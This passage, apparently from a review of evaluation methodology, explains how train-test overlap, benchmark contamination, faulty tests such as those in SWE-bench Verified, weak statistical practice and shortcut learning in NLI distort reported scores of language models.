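Elangovan and colleagues then sorted the test items of four other datasets by similarity to the training set and cut each list into quarters. A fine-tuned BERT scored as follows:

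| Dataset | Task | Measure | Least similar quarter | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC2GM | Finding names of genes | F1 | 75.4 | 85.9 |
| ChEMU | Finding names of chemicals in patents | F1 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| BC3ACT | Identifying articles on protein interactions | F1 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| SST-2 | Judging whether a film review is favourable | Accuracy | 92.8 | 92.9 |

Overlap mattered a good deal for the first two datasets and hardly at all for film reviews. When the film reviews are grouped by fixed levels of similarity instead, accuracy seems to rise from 85.0% in the least similar group to 96.8% in the most similar, but those groups hold only 1.1% and 3.5% of the items. Counting words is also a crude measure of similarity. It gives a perfect match between the training item "good movie" and the test item "it's still not a good movie", even though a model that had memorised the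 first would get the second wrong.

Items that resemble the training data may be easier, so the table alone doesn't prove that memory raised the scores. The AIMed result is stronger evidence because every item was tested under both splits and only the arrangement changed.

### Using the same test set for years

Even a clean split could become less reliable with repeated use. Researchers try many versions of a system and publish the one that scores highest, which tends to be one that was lucky on those particular items. After thousands of attempts by hundreds of teams, the top scores might reflect a lot of luck. Gorman and Bedrick thought this might explain why some of their rankings did not hold up.

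Liao and colleagues, however, cite several studies that checked whether long reuse had inflated scores on popular benchmarks and found little or no sign of it, in some cases after a decade. The benchmarks include ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; SQuAD, the Wikipedia reading test behind Fortune's headline; and more than 100 classification contests on the website Kaggle. Most of these studies concern classification, and Liao and colleagues warn that reuse may inflate scores more on tests in which a model predicts a number.

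Reuse is therefore a poor general reason to distrust old benchmarks. It may still matter when systems have similar scores, since inflation too small to notice in an overall score could determine which of two taggers 0.13 points apart ranks higher. The studies do not show whether the scores would hold on other kinds of text.

### Test items in the pretraining data

Developers who reuse a test set learn only which version of a system scores higher. Pretraining on web text can expose a model to the questions and answers themselves, and the tester usually cannot prevent this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways exposure can happen. A web crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the items. Similar questions may appear in the example sets that developers use for fine-tuning. A developer may also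 add the test items on purpose.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items drawn from the same distribution as the test. SNLI's official training set is of the last kind, so by this definition every SNLI score from a model fine-tuned on that set is contaminated. Such scores mislead readers who believe that the model had not seen the task before the test, but they misled nobody in 2019, because everyone knew that the models had been trained on the task.

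Developers have mostly looked for contamination by searching for exact matches. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of thirteen words that appeared in both a test item and the training data. Exact search requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private, and it misses reworded test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much it misses in Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They searched 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training sets for "semantic duplicates", meaning examples in different words that teach a model how to solve a test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.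 They also found about half of ZebraLogic's test set, a collection of logic puzzles, copied word for word into one of Olmo's training sets, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected.

Spiesberger and colleagues define contamination broadly. One of the MBPP exercises asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which anyone who has learned Python has probably written, so it is hard to distinguish contamination from ordinary learning. To address this, they tested whether the gains carried over to related benchmarks, and mostly they didn't.

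Likelihood tests require the probability that the model assigns to each word, but not the training data. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a text it has seen before. One test, Min-K%, averages over only the least likely words in an item, because an unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few words with very low probability. Another test compares the benchmark's published order with shuffled versions. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, note that later training by reinforcement learning can conceal contamination, and that a determined developer can evade every existing method.

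Testers who can see only a model's answers can write a new test to match the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new version, GSM1k. Accuracy tended to drop more for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems, which suggests that these models had seen those problems before. The leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy.

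This comparison works only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, lowered the scores of models they believed had not been trained on the test by about 21 points, because the reworded endings were harder. A drop on reworded items may also mean that a model relies on surface wording rather than memory. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* sets out to distinguish the two.

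### How much contamination raises scores

All these methods look for signs that a model has seen an item. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, argues that readers also need to know how much that exposure changed the model's score, which these methods leave out. A model may have seen an item and gained nothing from it, or may have been able to solve it anyway.

To measure the effect, Singh invented 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary secret that skill could not uncover. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the secrets for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on the same tasks. The models scored about 25%, which is chance, without the secret and between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher with it. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The gain varied with the model and the programming language,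 so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard figure.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports gains of a similar size. A model trained on 10,000 clean examples mixed with three copies of each of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced an even higher average of 61.2%.

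Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and tested them on the other half. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points when 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates, which was their estimate of the natural rate. The experiment shows how much contamination could raise a score, but it isn't evidence that contamination raised Olmo's, because they had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's actual data.

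Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report a rather different result in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained dozens of small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around a hundred the scores jumped to nearly the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect. The result probably differs from Singh's because of model size. Singh's models had 7 billion and 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Schaeffer and colleagues' largest had 344 million and could do hardly any mathematics, so it could learn little from the problems except their wording.

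Contamination can raise scores without changing how models rank. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models, mostly from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on four benchmarks, first with the original items and then with reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order, and no model moved more than three places. The method did detect a model deliberately trained on GSM8k's test items, which fell 17 places. But it missed models trained on the reworded items. Only a third set, made up of newly generated items, revealed them.

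Xiao and Cheng's explanation is that most models were trained on about as much of the benchmark data as their competitors. This is reassuring for a buyer choosing between two models, but it doesn't help someone who takes a score of 90% as evidence of understanding, because that inference depends on the score itself, not on the model's rank.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can combine with faulty tests. It has 500 tasks, drawn from twelve open-source Python projects, in which a model has to fix a reported problem without seeing the tests that will grade its work. To build it, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three developers per task, and released the selection in August 2024. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench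 Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it advised others to do the same.

OpenAI had noticed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, such as fixes for two other bugs.

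The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. That share amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500, which is still well above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If all 82 were impossible to pass by skill alone, the highest score a model could reach by skill would be 83.6%, so the slowdown near 80% may have been weak evidence about the models' ability.

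OpenAI tested separately for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to fifteen turns to see what they could recall. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the official solution word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code that one fix had changed, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 recited a fix. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

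On their own, overly strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them. The combination is worse, because a model that has memorized the original solution can supply details that the description left out, and so pass a task that a skilled programmer new to the project would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

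The two faults also need different remedies. Better tests would stop the benchmark from rejecting correct work, but the models would still have memorized the solutions. New tasks would avoid the memorized solutions but could have bad tests too. In September 2026, Epoch AI's evaluation page *SWE-bench Verified* carried the label "Flawed". Epoch AI cuts off network access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. These measures keep a model from looking up the answer but can't remove what it learned in pretraining.

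In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, partly because its checks found less contamination in that benchmark. Five months later it withdrew that advice too, after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the results of both audits but not its verdict on each task. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how the models would score on the sound tasks alone.

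## Statistical analysis of scores and of differences between models

Even a test set with correct answers and no leakage is only one of many that the same procedure could have produced. A model would have scored a little higher or lower on another. Suppose model A gets 80% of a 1,000-item test right and model B gets 82%. To judge whether B's lead is more than luck, we also need to know facts such as how often the models disagreed and whether the items came in groups.

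### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error (SE) is roughly how far a score would move if the testers drew new items from the same source. For a model that gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, the formula is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for A is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points, and for B it is 1.21. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Over repeated tests, about 95% of intervals computed this way will contain the model's true accuracy, which is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of such items.

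For the difference between two independent scores, the errors combine:

SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

This gives a standard error of 1.75 points, and a 95% interval for B's lead from −1.4 to 5.4 points. Researchers often divide the difference by its standard error to get a number called *z*. By convention, they call the difference significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally good models would produce a value that far from zero less than one time in twenty. Here *z* is 1.1, so the difference is not significant, and B may be no better than A.

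In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) collected these formulas for people who test language models and recommended reporting the standard error beside every score. Many testers still omit it. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and the error bars that companies publish nearly always show standard errors. A bar extending one standard error on each side contains the true accuracy only about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the scores are more precise than they are.

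The formulas also fail on small tests. If a model gets all 20 items of a test right, *p* = 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its accuracy on such items is certain. The Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the usual formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

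### Comparing two models on the same items

The calculation above treats A and B as if they had taken different tests, one of which might have been easier. In fact they answered the same 1,000 items, and only the items on which they disagree can separate them. Suppose there are 60 of these:

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B right** | 780 | 40 |
| **B wrong** | 20 | 160 |

Give each item a difference *d*, which is 1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average of *d* is (40 − 20) / 1,000, the same 2 points as before. Its standard error is

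SE(paired) = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

where Var(*d*), the variance of the differences, is 60/1,000 − 0.02², or 0.0596. The standard error is now 0.77 points, the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and *z* is 2.6. B's lead looks real. McNemar's test, the standard one for comparing two classifiers on the same items, uses only the disagreements. It computes (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7, and anything above 3.84 is significant.

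Pairing helps because the two models mostly get the same items wrong. If A and B had disagreed on 300 items, with B correct on 160 and A on 140, the paired standard error would be 1.73 points, almost the same as the unpaired one. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no further testing. But it does require each model's result on each item, and outsiders often have only the totals.

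### Items that come in groups

Now suppose that the 1,000 items are ten questions on each of 100 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so ten questions on one passage tell us less than ten questions on ten passages. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of items that share a passage:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*d*ⱼ − *d̄*))

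Here *d̄* is the average difference, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items *i* and *j* within the same passage. If every passage has *m* items and the differences within a passage have an average correlation of *r*, the formula reduces to

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, the multiplier is √2.8, or 1.67. The standard error rises from 0.77 to 1.29 points and *z* falls to 1.5. The interval for B's lead is now −0.5 to 4.5 points, which again includes zero.

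The correction can be much larger than this. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller applied the correction to an Anthropic model's DROP score, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. The score was therefore only about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

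### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a true difference of *δ* with that power, a paired comparison needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(*d*) / *δ*²

items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If B's true lead is 2 points and the models disagree as often as they did above, *n* is about 1,170. With ten questions to a passage and the same correlation, it is 2.8 times that, or nearly 3,300. Halving the difference multiplies either figure by about four.

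Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, worked out the smallest difference that GLUE's test sets could detect with 80% power against the best model of May 2020. They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result:

| Dataset | Test items (rounded) | Smallest detectable difference (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
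|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 150 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 1,700 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,800 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,800 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 391,000 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The first three datasets were too small for the claims researchers made with them. Because most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, Card and colleagues estimated the power and significance of the papers' claims. Only 46% of the claims were likely to have had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. They also found that a typical translation test of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point.

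Low power also distorts significant results. In the paired comparison of A and B, a lead must be at least 1.5 points to be significant. If B's true lead were half a point, most tests would not detect it, and any significant lead measured for B would be at least three times its true lead. When researchers publish mainly significant results, these overestimates accumulate in the literature.

### Variation in a model's own answers

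A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a score accordingly:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance arises because questions differ in difficulty and the test uses only a sample of them. Prediction variance arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs. If testers run every question *K* times and average the results, they divide the prediction variance by *K* but don't change the data variance.

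According to Wang, the prediction part is usually larger than the data part in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the data part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between models scoring near 50% has to reach 11 points to be significant if testers run each problem once and ignore the pairing. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

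Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how freely a model chooses among likely words, because the model at temperature zero behaves differently from the model people use, and its average score may change. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that answers still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests together. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union.

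The variance to include in an error bar depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Error bars for benchmark accuracy include only prediction variance. Those for generalised accuracy also include variance from the choice of questions, which makes them wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

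Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models. In these regressions, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the questions are treated as a random sample from a larger population. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but they rest on more assumptions.

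They can also reveal differences that an average hides. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One task is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models' accuracy varied more from question to question on the table problems than on the arguments, but they were less likely to get the same table problem right on one run and wrong on the next.

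Anyone who takes a score as evidence of understanding is interested in generalised accuracy, not just accuracy on the benchmark's own items. Yet some published error bars cover only benchmark accuracy. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and its published intervals reflect only repeated runs of those tasks. These intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated the intervals to include variation between tasks and between the programs that connect the models to the computer, and found that they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

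### Comparing many models at once

Ranking *k* models involves *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and each one is another chance for a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a statistically significant difference.

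The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It cut the false alarms in the simulation to 4%. In the paired comparison of A and B, the *p*-value is about 1%, which means that two equally good models would produce a gap of 2 points or more about 1% of the time. That is significant if A and B are the only models tested. If they are two of four models, there are six possible comparisons, so the threshold falls to 0.05/6, or 0.83%, and the result narrowly misses it. Holm's method is less strict but protects equally well against false alarms. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

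Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three differences was not significant under an equally defensible method (*p* = 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033), so a ranking that relies on it has little value.

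Large tests have this problem too. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only total scores, though, and a paired analysis, which compares models question by question, might have found some of these gaps significant.

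The correction has to count every comparison made, including unpublished ones. Messing cites Llama 4, where 27 private versions were tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, before the best score was published. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know about the other 26 versions.

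### Prompt wording, random seeds and automated judges

Testers choose both the test items and the wording of the prompt. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating such choices as if they made no difference. For example, someone might ask a model to count the objects in thousands of lists, always in the same words, and then report how well it can count. On several tasks, sources of variation other than sampling error were too large to ignore, and some seemed far larger than it.

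Many tests also use another language model as a judge to grade answers that a simple program can't check. Messing extends the standard error to cover these choices. Leaving out the interactions between them, the formula is

SE² = σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(wordings)/*V* + σ²(judges)/*M*

for *N* items, *V* wordings and *M* judges, where each σ² is the variance from that source. Adding items reduces only the first term. Suppose A and B took their test with one wording, and that changing the wording typically moves the gap between them by 1 point. Even without grouped items, the standard error is then √(0.77² + 1²), or 1.26 points, and no number of extra items could bring it below 1. Averaging over five wordings would reduce it to 0.89, and B's lead would be significant again.

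Messing measured these sources of variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges and five wordings. Differences between judges, including in how they reacted to particular answers and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

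More data can make intervals less reliable. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Messing computed 95% intervals from a single judge and wording and checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and wordings. With 2,000 matches, only 78% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the result from one judge and wording.

How much wording matters depends partly on which wordings count as the same test. Messing tried four prompt wordings on MMLU, which needs no judge, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many replies that ran on until they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording from a minor source of variance to 70% of the total.

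*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning had made models more self-interested, and found that 73 to 96% of the noise came from the models' own randomness and at most 16% from the judge. This is almost the reverse of Messing's result on judges, but the two studies measured different things. Kaplan had the same judge regrade the same answers, which shows how consistent that judge is. Messing compared different judges, which can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent.

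Kaplan's results also show the effect of the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmful medical advice twice, changing only the seed. The share of its answers that the judge accepted fell by 30.6 points in one run and 25.3 in the other. Someone who compares two training methods using one trained copy of each can easily mistake the effect of the seed for a difference between the methods, however many test items they use.

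Averaging over judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If three judges all overrate long answers, they will agree with one another and still be wrong, and their agreement will narrow the uncertainty interval. The International Network therefore recommends checking judges against human grades for a representative sample.

### Chance and cause

A significance test can show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference in scores, but neither it nor any other method in this section can show what caused the difference.

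Suppose the test that A and B took was an NLI test, and that 30 of the 40 items only B got right were contradictions with the word "not" in the hypothesis. In this dataset the word strongly predicts the label, and B has learned to look for it. On the remaining disagreements, A was right on 20 items and B on 10. B's overall lead was still not luck, as the paired test indicated. With 10,000 items of the same kind, the standard error would fall to 0.24 points and *z* would rise above 8. Readers would then be more confident that B is better at judging what follows from a sentence, but, as with the email signature, they would have no better grounds for that conclusion.

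A mixed model can include the presence of "not" as a factor and estimate the difference between A and B after adjusting for its effect. But researchers first have to suspect that the word affects scores and mark the items that contain it.

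## Shortcut learning and right answers for the wrong reasons

Model B, which beat model A on the NLI test by looking for the word "not", had learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Relying on the email signature or the chest drain was also a shortcut.

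In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it easily sorted new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, even though people take it for granted that shape is what matters.

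A shortcut is harder to detect than memorisation. The SNLI classifier scored almost perfectly on its training pairs but much lower on the test set, which made the problem easy to see. The same comparison doesn't expose the position rule, because the rule works just as well on new pictures as on the training pictures.

### Why training finds shortcuts and random splits miss them

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for one item is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. Any feature that helps predict the label reduces the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

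In a hypothetical NLI dataset of 100 items, the three labels are about equally common, and the word "not" occurs in 30 of the hypotheses. Of those 30 items, 24 are contradictions, 3 are entailments and 3 are neutral. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of one third, for an average loss of 1.10. If it learns to give "contradiction" 80% and the other labels 10% each whenever "not" appears, its average loss on those 30 items falls to 0.64. The model only has to detect one word to do this, whereas the intended solution involves working out what two sentences mean and comparing them.

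The link is much too strong to be luck. If a share *p̂* of the *n* items with the word have a certain label, and the share would be *p*₀ without any link, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*) = (0.8 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 30) = 5.4

Without reading the premise, a program can answer "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" and guess otherwise. It gets 24 of the 30 items that contain the word right and about 23 of the other 70, for an accuracy of about 47%, compared with 33% for guessing alone. Few of the other 70 items are contradictions, so answering "entailment" for all of them instead of guessing gets about 30 right and raises the accuracy to about 54%.

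A random split can't expose this program's shortcut. It assigns items to the test set by chance, so "not" accompanies contradiction about as often there as in the training set, and the program scores about 47% on both.

*Learning Shortcuts*, a short survey by Bihani and Rayz (2024), reports findings that language models learn shortcuts mostly early in training. Many of the cues are common words, so relying on them reduces the loss quickly. Items that the model already gets right with high confidence then add little to the loss, so training does less to make the model learn anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training methods favour simple functions, although they concede that strong claims about this are possible only for simple cases. What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. For example, a convolutional network, which scans the whole picture for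 the same patterns, could not have used the position of the stars and moons.

Some shortcuts are worse than others. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* describes three things a model might learn: spurious correlations, heuristics, and the true meaning of the words in combination. The first two are shortcuts by the definition above. Someone who uses the heuristic that "good" is a sign of praise will be right much more often on a new company's emails than someone who relies on a spurious correlation with company A's signature.

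### Classifiers that never read the premise

In 2018, two groups tested how much of NLI a program could solve from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

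Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than a program that always gives the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. Another of the six has questions about the participants in an event, for example whether a judge was aware of a dismissal. The network scored 86.6% on it without premises, while the best published system, which had them, scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, the network did no better than the program.

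Annotators had to write three hypotheses for each SNLI caption, and they fell into time-saving habits that left cues to the labels. These cues are called annotation artefacts. Some of the habits go back to the sample in the annotators' instructions, which described two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis mentions "animals" and "outdoors", and Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The neutral sample adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became a sign of the neutral label. To contradict a caption, annotators often wrote that nobody was there or that the people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They also wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length is also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

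The cue in the 100-item example is much stronger than any of these. None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier reached 67% by combining many weak cues, which are hard to find by reading through the data.

A high score without premises proves that a model *could* do well by relying on artefacts, but a model that has the premises may use them. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. They then tested three leading NLI models. The best of them, DIIN, scored as follows:

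| Test set | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The table better supports a weaker conclusion, that the overall scores exaggerated how well these models could draw inferences, but the models did draw some. On the hard items the cues point to the wrong answer, so a model that followed the same cues as fastText would get nearly all of them wrong. DIIN got 72.7% of them right on SNLI, which it could hardly have done without using the premise. Some hard items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

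Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from Lloyd Morgan, an early student of animal behaviour. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its performance. The rule is sensible, but the explanation has to cover the whole score. On SNLI, artefacts in the hypothesis account for a score of 67%, but DIIN scored 86.5%.

A model may also guess well without the premise because it knows facts about the world. One dataset of science questions includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and a model that has learned this fact might reasonably guess that the premise entails it. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though it isn't really inference from a premise. The hypothesis-only score doesn't distinguish between a model that uses this knowledge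 and one that exploits annotators' habits.

Hypothesis-only classifiers are still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one to help train a second model to depend less on dataset artefacts.

### HANS and the rules about shared words

A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other items. A program that answered "entailment" for all such items would therefore usually be right about them.

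McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models use this rule and two narrower ones:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it.

They first counted the items in MNLI's training set that supported or contradicted each rule. They then built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 items each. In half of the items the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. A BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. The last two columns below give its accuracy on HANS:

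| Rule | A case where it fails | MNLI items for and against | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

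The separate figures for the six groups show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, although its average of about 55% looks like guessing. When the two sentences only swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", it got none of the items right.

HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS items, while similar workers averaged 92% on MNLI. But the HANS workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes didn't come from the three rules. Three linguists averaged 97%.

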